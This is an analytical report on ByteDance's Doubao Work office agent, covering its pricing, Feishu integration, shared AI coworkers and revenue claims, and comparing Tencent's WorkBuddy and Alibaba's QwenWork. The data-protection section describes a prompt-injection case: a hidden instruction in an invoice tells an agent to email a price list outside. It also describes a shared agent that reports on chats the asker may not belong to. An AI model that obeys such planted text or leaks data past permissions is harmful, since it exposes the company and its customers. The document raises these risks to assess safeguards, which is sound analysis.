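The standard plan cost about half as much as ChatGPT Plus, which 龙 puts at 135 yuan. At Volcano Engine's list prices, 68 yuan would buy about 25 of the agent tasks in the earlier example, or slightly more than one per working day. Someone who gave the agent bigger jobs all day would need a larger plan.

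Companies may pay by the token instead, as insiders said in September.

The choice of model also affects how much work a user gets for the money. On November 12 ByteDance added outside models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, alongside its own Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). Each model has a label showing how quickly it uses up the allowance (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*). A user can correct a short email with a model that uses little of the allowance and save the rest for a market analysis.

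The insiders had expected companies to pay the suppliers of outside models directly. With an allowance, the customer pays ByteDance even when using a rival's model. This makes outside models less of a threat to Volcano Engine's revenue, though ByteDance presumably has to pay the rival or pay to run the model itself.

### How a request runs inside Feishu

Suppose an account manager at a car-parts maker asks Doubao Work, inside Feishu, to list late orders and draft a message to each customer. The example is invented, but the sequence follows Jiemian's description.

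1. The account manager has already logged in to Feishu. Doubao Work acts under that identity, so it needs no separate account and starts with the person's name and place in the organization.
2. It also takes on the account manager's access rights, so it should not be able to open anything the account manager cannot.
3. It looks for relevant material in the company's documents, meetings, chats, calendars and knowledge base. Here it might find the order spreadsheet, along with a chat in which the factory promised a new delivery date.
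4. It calls functions in Feishu to do the work. One might read the rows of the spreadsheet, and another might create a document for the drafts. If the delivery dates are in a different program, the agent needs a connector, a piece of software that links the two.
5. It puts the list and the drafts back into Feishu, where colleagues can correct, discuss and reuse them.

Mistakes become more serious once the agent can change things as well as read them. If it misreads a date while drafting messages, the account manager can delete the drafts, but if it also sends them, customers may hear about a delay that does not exist. The review that Jiemian describes comes after the agent has finished, too late to stop an email, so a cautious company would require a person's approval before the agent sends anything outside the company.

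### Feishu 8.0's command-line interface

Feishu 8.0, launched on September 15, gave agents many more functions to call. The number available through Feishu's command-line interface (CLI) rose from 247 in March to 767 by September, 董 reported.

With a command-line interface, the user types instructions instead of clicking on menus. To arrange a meeting on screen, an employee opens the calendar, picks a time and adds colleagues one by one. An agent using the command line can send the same details in a single line of text. It could also operate the on-screen calendar, but it would have to interpret an image of the page, find the right button and check that the click worked. That is slower, usually uses more tokens and can fail when a designer moves the button.

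The functions let agents write documents, work with Feishu's database-style tables, search the company's cloud drive and start approval requests. Feishu 8.0 would also let employees call an agent from a comment in a document and have it revise the text there.

The increase to 767 is a rough measure of progress. If reading, changing and deleting a calendar entry count as three functions, the total can grow quickly without agents being able to do many new kinds of work. The total also doesn't measure how reliably the commands work. A customer that wants to automate expense claims needs to know whether the few approval functions do what its rules require.

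Outside agents can also use Feishu's functions, either through the CLI or through MCP, a widely used standard for linking AI models to tools. This openness helped Feishu early in the year, when people were trying the open-source agent OpenClaw. It also means Doubao Work has to compete for Feishu's own customers, since a company can keep its documents in Feishu and use another supplier's agent. ByteDance could later reserve the best functions for its own agent, but it would lose customers who chose Feishu partly because they could use others.

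### The shared AI coworkers

Jiemian argues that an agent that works for one employee does little to reduce the time a team spends waiting for answers and repeating information. It cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which only 21% of companies had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows.

ByteDance's answer is an agent that a whole team shares. It presented Doubao Work Partner in September, and by December 3 it had opened an upgraded version, called AI coworkers, to enterprise customers. According to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026), a company gives the agent a name, a department and a manager, and adds it to the organization through an approval process. Employees can then give it tasks in chats, documents and meetings. If the company authorizes it, the agent can also look up and change records in other systems, such as those for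 customer relations or factory production. New customers get a 14-day free trial.

The technology site 爱范儿 had early access to the September version and tried it in its newsroom. Its article *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队 Agent 拉进了工作群* (2026) compares this version to Claude Tag, a shared agent that Anthropic put into the workplace chat program Slack. According to 爱范儿, Slack depends on other companies' programs for documents, spreadsheets and approvals, while Feishu has its own, so an agent in Feishu has less to piece together.

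The staff had written a small program that formats articles for WeChat. They added the agent to their group chat, gave it the program and asked colleagues for suggestions. Someone wanted a button to download an article as a Markdown text file. The agent recorded the request. When told to build the button, it unpacked the program, changed the code and posted a new version in the chat in under ten minutes. A colleague then found a bug, which the agent also fixed.

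The ten-minute figure is 爱范儿's own, not ByteDance's, but it covers only the first version, before anyone had found the bug. The site does not compare it with the time a programmer would have needed. Its staff are also comfortable with new software and wrote about the product very favorably. The trial shows that a small team could pass one job around without explaining it again to a new chatbot each time, but a factory that lets the agent change its stock records would be taking a much greater risk.

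ByteDance intended the coworker service for more demanding uses. It said more than 1,000 companies had connected to the service by early December, for work ranging from weekly reports to restocking shops and checking quality documents. It did not say how many were paying, and some may have been on free trials.

### Data protection, and what remains unproven

ByteDance promises that Doubao Work will stay within the limits a customer sets. As with the enterprise edition, administrators can check its permissions and a record of its use.

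The basic rule for a personal agent is simple, because only one person's access rights apply. A shared agent has its own rights, which may be wider than those of the employee using it. During 爱范儿's trial, staff in one chat asked the agent what colleagues had been discussing in another. It read the second chat and reported its conclusions.

Suppose managers are planning layoffs in the second chat. The agent belongs to both chats, but the employee asking the question belongs only to the first. A safe system would have to check the rights of the agent, the employee and everyone else who will see the answer. 爱范儿 writes that Feishu's permission rules still applied, but 爱范儿's staff had asked about a chat for sharing tools, which was unlikely to contain secrets. The agent described its access as depending on which chats, files and applications it was authorized to use. If that is the whole rule,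 the system doesn't check the rights of the person asking.

The agent's memory could cause a similar problem. Jiemian describes it as an advantage that a project's knowledge stays with the company when an employee leaves. But an administrator who blocks the agent's access to a file also needs to be sure that the agent will not repeat what it has already learned from that file.

Agents can also mistake text in a document for an instruction. A dishonest supplier might hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to email the company's price list to an outside address. Agents built on language models are generally vulnerable to this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. Access rights alone do not prevent it, because the agent may be allowed both to read the invoice and to send email.

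The November additions let employees choose Kimi or DeepSeek. ByteDance might run these models on its own servers or send requests to their developers, and customers need to know which, because sending requests out means another company handles their data. Users can also import past conversations and memories from outside products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作上线三个月* (2026). That saves them from starting again, but an employee could import confidential material from a previous job.

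ByteDance may have dealt with all of these problems, so they don't prove that Doubao Work is unsafe. But the published descriptions of its safeguards come from the company and from journalists covering its launches. A test in which outside specialists tried to obtain files they had no right to see would be much better evidence, and apparently nobody had published one by early December.

### The results after three months

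On November 18, 85 days after Doubao Work's launch, ByteDance announced on a promotional poster that the product had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annualized revenue from enterprise customers. Tencent published a higher number of daily users for its rival agent, WorkBuddy, the same day.

Eight million is about 4% of the 200 million people who used the Doubao app each day. Someone who asks for one summary counts the same as someone who runs tasks all morning. Some of the 8 million were probably still in their free month, and ByteDance did not say how many paid or whether the figure included people who used the agent only inside Feishu.

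The revenue works out to about 167 million yuan a month, though ByteDance did not say which period's revenue it had scaled up. By industry custom, a month is the shortest reasonable period to use and a quarter is steadier, according to 吕's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026), but the product had not yet existed for a full quarter.

The amount is large but possible. In the earlier example, a company whose 1,000 employees each gave an agent two tasks a day would pay 1.38 million yuan a year, so about 1,450 such companies would bring in 2 billion yuan. Together they would have 1.45 million employees, well under the 8 million daily users. If ByteDance has cut its prices as sharply as the insiders predicted, it would need considerably more use to reach the same total.

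The 2 billion yuan in revenue comes only from companies, while the 8 million users apparently include individuals, many of whom pay nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the two figures and conclude that each user brings in 250 yuan a year.

Some of the revenue may also predate Doubao Work. Most of Feishu's new customers were already buying its AI products, and ByteDance was combining one of these, aily, with Doubao Work. If ByteDance moved aily's contracts into Doubao Work's total, part of the 2 billion yuan was already in Feishu's annualized revenue, and adding the two figures would count that part twice.

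This matters for judging whether Chinese companies will pay for office agents. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI company AInnovation, doubted it. Zhang argued in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) that companies in China had not fully developed the habit of paying for software by subscription, and that an agent would have to prove that it cut costs or improved efficiency. Two billion yuan of new spending in three months would be strong evidence against that view. If much of the money came from existing contracts, or from companies trying agents for the first time, the evidence would be weaker, and renewals in late 2027 would be a better test.

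ByteDance published no costs or profit for Doubao Work, and serving free users could be very expensive. If each of the 8 million daily users gave the agent one task a day like those in the example, the computing would cost about 22 million yuan a day at list prices, or 8 billion yuan a year. That is four times the announced enterprise revenue. The true cost was probably much lower, since list prices normally include a profit and many people must have asked for less. But even a quarter of the list-price figure would use up all the enterprise revenue.

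The reorganization alone also doesn't explain the results. Doubao Work appeared 26 days after Feishu's developers joined Zhao's team and one day after the TRAE and Coze teams did, so ByteDance must have built most of it while Feishu was still independent. The merger may have made more difference afterwards, by helping the developers finish Feishu 8.0 and the AI coworkers, or by letting Volcano Engine's salespeople offer the agent to customers who had never used Feishu. Judging the effect on sales would require ByteDance to publish how much of the 2 billion yuan came from customers who were new to both businesses.

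## How Tencent and Alibaba reorganized their office AI teams in the same summer

Tencent and Alibaba both reorganized their office AI teams shortly before ByteDance did. Alibaba confirmed on July 2, 2026 that it was merging three AI agents. On July 20, Tencent moved the team behind one of its agents into the department that ran another, and ByteDance broke up Feishu ten days later. Tencent and Alibaba were combining new, overlapping products, and neither broke up an established office business to do it.

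Caijing magazine traces the overlap at all three companies to OpenClaw's popularity in early 2026, when each company let several teams build their own agents. By the summer, the companies had a better idea of what users wanted, and the duplicate products were tying up developers and computing power. OpenClaw can't fully explain the overlap, because Alibaba had launched one of its agents in September 2025.

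Caijing's July 21 article also reported that ByteDance was discussing closely integrating Feishu and Doubao's office functions. ByteDance may have been responding to Alibaba's merger, but it was planning its own before Alibaba launched the combined product on July 27.

### Tencent moves QClaw in with WorkBuddy

In its March 2026 results, Tencent named QClaw and a new office agent, WorkBuddy, as separate products. It later had a third agent, Marvis. In July it moved QClaw's product center into Cloud Product Department Six, the part of Tencent Cloud that runs WorkBuddy.

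Accounts differ on how many people moved. 董 says the whole center was transferred, but 窦 (2026), in *AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法*, relays a report that only some of the teams would join WorkBuddy. Either way, Tencent had decided to concentrate on WorkBuddy.

Reports of the move name the department but not its head. Liu Yi, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, spoke at WorkBuddy's first large conference in early September and said Tencent wanted to make WorkBuddy the operating system of the agent era. Liu is therefore one of the product's public representatives, but may not run it.

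Tencent kept its coding tool CodeBuddy as a separate product and left its workplace app, WeCom, with its own AI assistant, Dayuan. An employee told 虎嗅网 that chief executive Ma Huateng wanted every Tencent system to connect to WorkBuddy (*腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy*, 2026). But when WorkBuddy connects to WeCom, it runs alongside Dayuan, which controls access to sensitive material such as chat records.

If an employee asks WorkBuddy what a supplier promised in a WeCom chat, WorkBuddy has to get the information through WeCom's assistant, which releases it only with authorization. Doubao Work can search Feishu directly, using the employee's own access rights. Tencent's arrangement takes more coordination, but the team responsible for WeCom's chats keeps control of them.

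The two assistants can still use the same model. Tencent released Hy4, the latest of its Hunyuan models, on November 4 and put it into both WorkBuddy and Dayuan, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). On October 29, Tencent had introduced Buddy One, which connects WorkBuddy to Tencent's document and meeting software and to customers' internal systems. So Tencent was linking its office products without putting all their developers under one manager.

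### Alibaba combines three agents into QwenWork

Alibaba's three agents came from different teams and did somewhat different jobs. The launch dates below come from 智东西's *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026), and the team information comes from 窦.

| Agent | Launched | Developed by | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleRun | September 2025 | A start-up team within Alibaba Cloud | Running repeatable tasks on remote servers |
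| QoderWork | January 2026 | Another start-up team within Alibaba Cloud | Operating programs and files on the user's computer |
| Wukong | March 2026 | DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app | Working with a company's DingTalk accounts, permissions and applications |

Chen Yusen, who was born in 1992, took charge of all three. At 22, Chen founded Chaitin, a cybersecurity company that Alibaba Cloud later bought, according to 杨 (2026), in *报道称阿里拟整合 QoderWork、悟空、MuleRun 三大 Agent 产品*. Chen then built MuleRun. In mid-June 2026, Chen Yusen became head of both DingTalk and Alibaba's Wukong business unit, replacing DingTalk's founder, Chen Hang, who had stepped down after a controversy. It was DingTalk's second change of chief executive in 15 months.

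Within a week, Chen Yusen had started merging the MuleRun and Wukong teams, and QoderWork was added in early July. Chen chose QoderWork as the basis of the combined product, even though MuleRun was Chen's own project and Wukong belonged to the unit Chen now ran.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, reportedly told staff that QoderWork ranked first among the group's AI tools by daily users, weekly users and tokens. Wukong, by contrast, was still half-finished. 窦 relays complaints from inside Alibaba that Wukong confused adding text to a DingTalk document with overwriting existing text, and that pictures disappeared during edits. Companies would have been reluctant to give such an agent access to their contracts.

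MuleRun was further along commercially, but mostly outside China. It had business users in 43 countries, and 34% of its users paid more than $200 a month. Those customers are now in much the same position as Lark's, because the new product is named after a Chinese assistant and Alibaba is building it into a Chinese workplace app. Alibaba told reporters that all three services would upgrade "seamlessly" and that users would keep their rights, which is very similar to what ByteDance promised.

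Alibaba launched the combined product, QwenWork, on July 27 as a desktop program in small-scale testing, and planned a web version and one inside DingTalk (Chen and Lv, 2026, *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI*). A public test followed in early August. DingTalk remained a separate product.

A person close to DingTalk told Caijing that merging the products would be easier than merging the people. The developers of two agents now had to work on a product built around a third team's code, and all three teams had recently competed for the same computing power.

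### Who controls and who sells each agent

The table shows the three arrangements as they stood in November.

| | Doubao Work (ByteDance) | WorkBuddy (Tencent) | QwenWork (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the product | Zhao Qi's Doubao team | Tencent Cloud | Chen Yusen |
| Who sells it to companies | Volcano Engine, under Tan Dai | Tencent Cloud | Probably Chen's organization |
| Main workplace app | Feishu, developed by the same team | WeCom, which has its own assistant | DingTalk, also under Chen |
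| Runs other companies' models | Yes, since November 12 | Yes, from the start | Unclear |

The entry for QwenWork's sales is an inference. Reports of Alibaba's merger mention products and developers but no transfer of sales staff, so DingTalk probably kept its salespeople. Alibaba Cloud may sell QwenWork too.

None of the agents works only with its owner's workplace app. QoderWork, for example, could already connect to WeChat and Feishu before the merger. But the apps do affect which companies buy each agent. *字节三个男人，盘出两张豆包脸* (龚, 2026), a commentary on ByteDance's AI managers, describes WorkBuddy's customers as mainly existing users of WeCom and Tencent Cloud, including hospitals, universities and power plants. QwenWork sells to carmakers, other manufacturers and farming businesses that use DingTalk or Alibaba Cloud, and Doubao Work to manufacturers and consumer brands on Feishu. A company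 that already keeps its staff list and documents in one of these apps has less to set up if it chooses the matching agent.

All three companies focused on one main office agent and connected it to a workplace app they owned, for similar reasons. A Feishu insider told Chen and Lv that ByteDance wanted to reduce duplicated work and expand beyond the limited market for traditional office software. People at Alibaba likewise described wasted resources to Caijing.

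ByteDance differs most in separating the people who develop the agent from the people who sell it. If a hospital wants WorkBuddy to read its patient-record system, the salesperson and the developers both work for Tencent Cloud. ByteDance would split a similar request between Tan's staff and Zhao's.

Tencent Cloud also sells model access, so it can already offer companies an agent and the models behind it. It announced WorkBuddy's launch abroad and launched the model platform TokenHub at the same event in May (*Tencent Rolls Out New AI Tools and Enterprise Solutions for Global Markets*, 2026). ByteDance had to merge two sales forces to offer both. Moving Doubao Work's developers to Volcano Engine as well would have separated them from the team behind the Doubao app, and ByteDance hopes the app's users will also use its agent at work.

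At Tencent, WorkBuddy's developers need the WeCom team's cooperation to access a company's chats. Zhao controls both the agent and Feishu at ByteDance, and Chen Yusen controls both QwenWork and DingTalk at Alibaba, so each can settle such questions alone. Alibaba's structure is the simplest of the three on paper, at least if Chen also controls sales. But Chen still has to work with Alibaba Cloud, which sells the Qwen models and whose start-up teams built two of the three original agents.

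### Conflicting counts of WorkBuddy's users

Figures for WorkBuddy's use in the summer are hard to reconcile, partly because they measure different things.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20.97 million | Visits during the month | The research firm Analysys, cited by 董 |
| July | 11.15 million | Monthly users | An AI product ranking, cited by 董 |
| July | Over 13 million | Daily users | Caijing |
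| November | Over 10 million | Daily users | Tencent |

The two July figures cannot both be right if they cover the same product. Anyone who uses WorkBuddy on any day in July is also a user for that month, so the monthly figure must be at least as high as the daily one.

Analysys's figure works out to about 700,000 visits a day, far fewer than 13 million, but it may cover only visits to WorkBuddy's website and leave out people who opened the desktop program. The product ranking could have missed users in the same way.

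Caijing may also have called a monthly figure daily. Thirteen million monthly users would be fairly close to the ranking's 11.15 million. It would also fit better with Tencent's November report of "over 10 million" daily users, which came after a quarter of very fast growth in WorkBuddy's revenue. If WorkBuddy had already had 13 million daily users in July, either it had lost users by November or Tencent reported its total conservatively. The safest reading is that WorkBuddy had at least 11 million monthly users in July and that its daily total for that month is unknown.

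The November number is much more reliable because it appears in Tencent's third-quarter results statement. WorkBuddy's daily users consumed more than 100 trillion tokens a day, which Tencent believed made WorkBuddy China's largest AI application by that measure. The average is about 10 million tokens per user a day, or roughly ten of the agent tasks in the earlier cost example. A small number of users probably account for much of the total. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said some users spent as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens.

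### WorkBuddy's and Doubao Work's revenue

ByteDance published Doubao Work's results at 7:57 p.m. on November 18, three minutes before Tencent's earnings call began. 虎嗅网 took the timing as an attempt to upstage Tencent. ByteDance could already have known that WorkBuddy had more daily users, since IT168 had reported the number at 4:56 that afternoon. But Tencent had never disclosed WorkBuddy's revenue, and its results statement left it out too.

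Lau said on the call that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue, based on the latest seven days, was more than $500 million. 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* adds that its third-quarter revenue was more than five times that of the second quarter, and that 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers.

龚 wrote that WorkBuddy's figure was more than twice Doubao Work's annualized revenue, but based on the published numbers, it was about 1.8 times as high. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan is about $282 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Both companies gave minimums, so the claim could still be true, but nobody outside them can know that.

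Even the 1.8 ratio is rough, because the two figures cover different income. Doubao Work's figure covers only enterprise customers, over a period ByteDance did not specify. Lau gave WorkBuddy's total revenue, which presumably includes individual subscribers. Adding individual subscriptions to Doubao Work's figure would narrow the gap, but some of Doubao Work's revenue may come from older Feishu contracts, and removing those would widen it.

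Tencent also chose a favorable week. 虎嗅网's *小微日活3000万* (2026) notes that the week was close to the release of Hy4 and the end of a free offer on November 15, when use was near a peak. If revenue that week was 20% above normal, the normal rate would be about $417 million a year, 1.5 times Doubao Work's.

Lau used the term "gross revenue", so the $500 million apparently includes money that Tencent has to pass on to other model developers. WorkBuddy runs Kimi and DeepSeek as well as Tencent's own models, and Lau called it the largest customer of almost every Chinese developer of open-weight models (models that others can download and run). Tencent did not say how much of the total it keeps.

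There are signs that it keeps little or none. At 100 trillion tokens a day, $500 million a year works out to about 1.4 US cents per million tokens. Even cached input for Doubao 2.1 Pro costs about 17 cents per million, so WorkBuddy's users must be getting most of their tokens free or from much cheaper models. Tencent's new Hy4 flash, which costs a twentieth as much per task as Hy4, may make this easier to afford.

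According to Tencent's accounts, its AI products together reduced adjusted operating profit for the third quarter by 15.2 billion yuan, from 83.3 billion to 68.1 billion. These products include WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy, the Yuanbao assistant, the WeChat agent Xiaowei and the Hunyuan models. Tencent did not give WorkBuddy's share. At its November rate, WorkBuddy would bring in about 0.9 billion yuan a quarter.

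These results are poor evidence for judging the reorganizations. WorkBuddy launched in March, more than five months before Doubao Work, and was growing before QClaw's team arrived. Tencent also advertised it heavily, and 董 cites a media estimate of nearly 100 million yuan for outdoor and airport ads in four cities. According to 龚, employees often started using WorkBuddy on their own and then got their companies to buy it, which would help a product with an early start whichever department ran it.

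What Tencent charges for may matter more. 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线* (2026) contrasts Tencent's token charges with traditional software subscriptions. On the earnings call, Lau compared charging for tokens to online games, where players who want more can keep buying items. Tencent still charges by the seat as well, with WorkBuddy's enterprise price starting at 198 yuan per person per month. ByteDance was also moving its office AI toward token pricing, and neither company needed a reorganization to change its prices.

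### Alibaba's figures

Alibaba had apparently not published user numbers or revenue for QwenWork by early December, so ranking all three agents is impossible. The closest available figure is for DingTalk, which had revenue of more than 4 billion yuan in 2025, according to Caijing, compared with a little over 3 billion for Feishu.

Feishu was growing fast enough that it may have overtaken DingTalk by the summer. Alibaba could still offer QwenWork to DingTalk's large base of manufacturers, schools, government offices and small firms, but DingTalk's 4 billion yuan came from the older office business.

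Alibaba's cloud unit was in a stronger position. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan gave it 42% of China's market for "full-stack" AI cloud services, which range from chips and computing to models, in the first half of 2026. IDC ranked Volcano Engine first, but looked only at model access, so the two findings don't conflict. Neither measures how many companies pay for an office agent.
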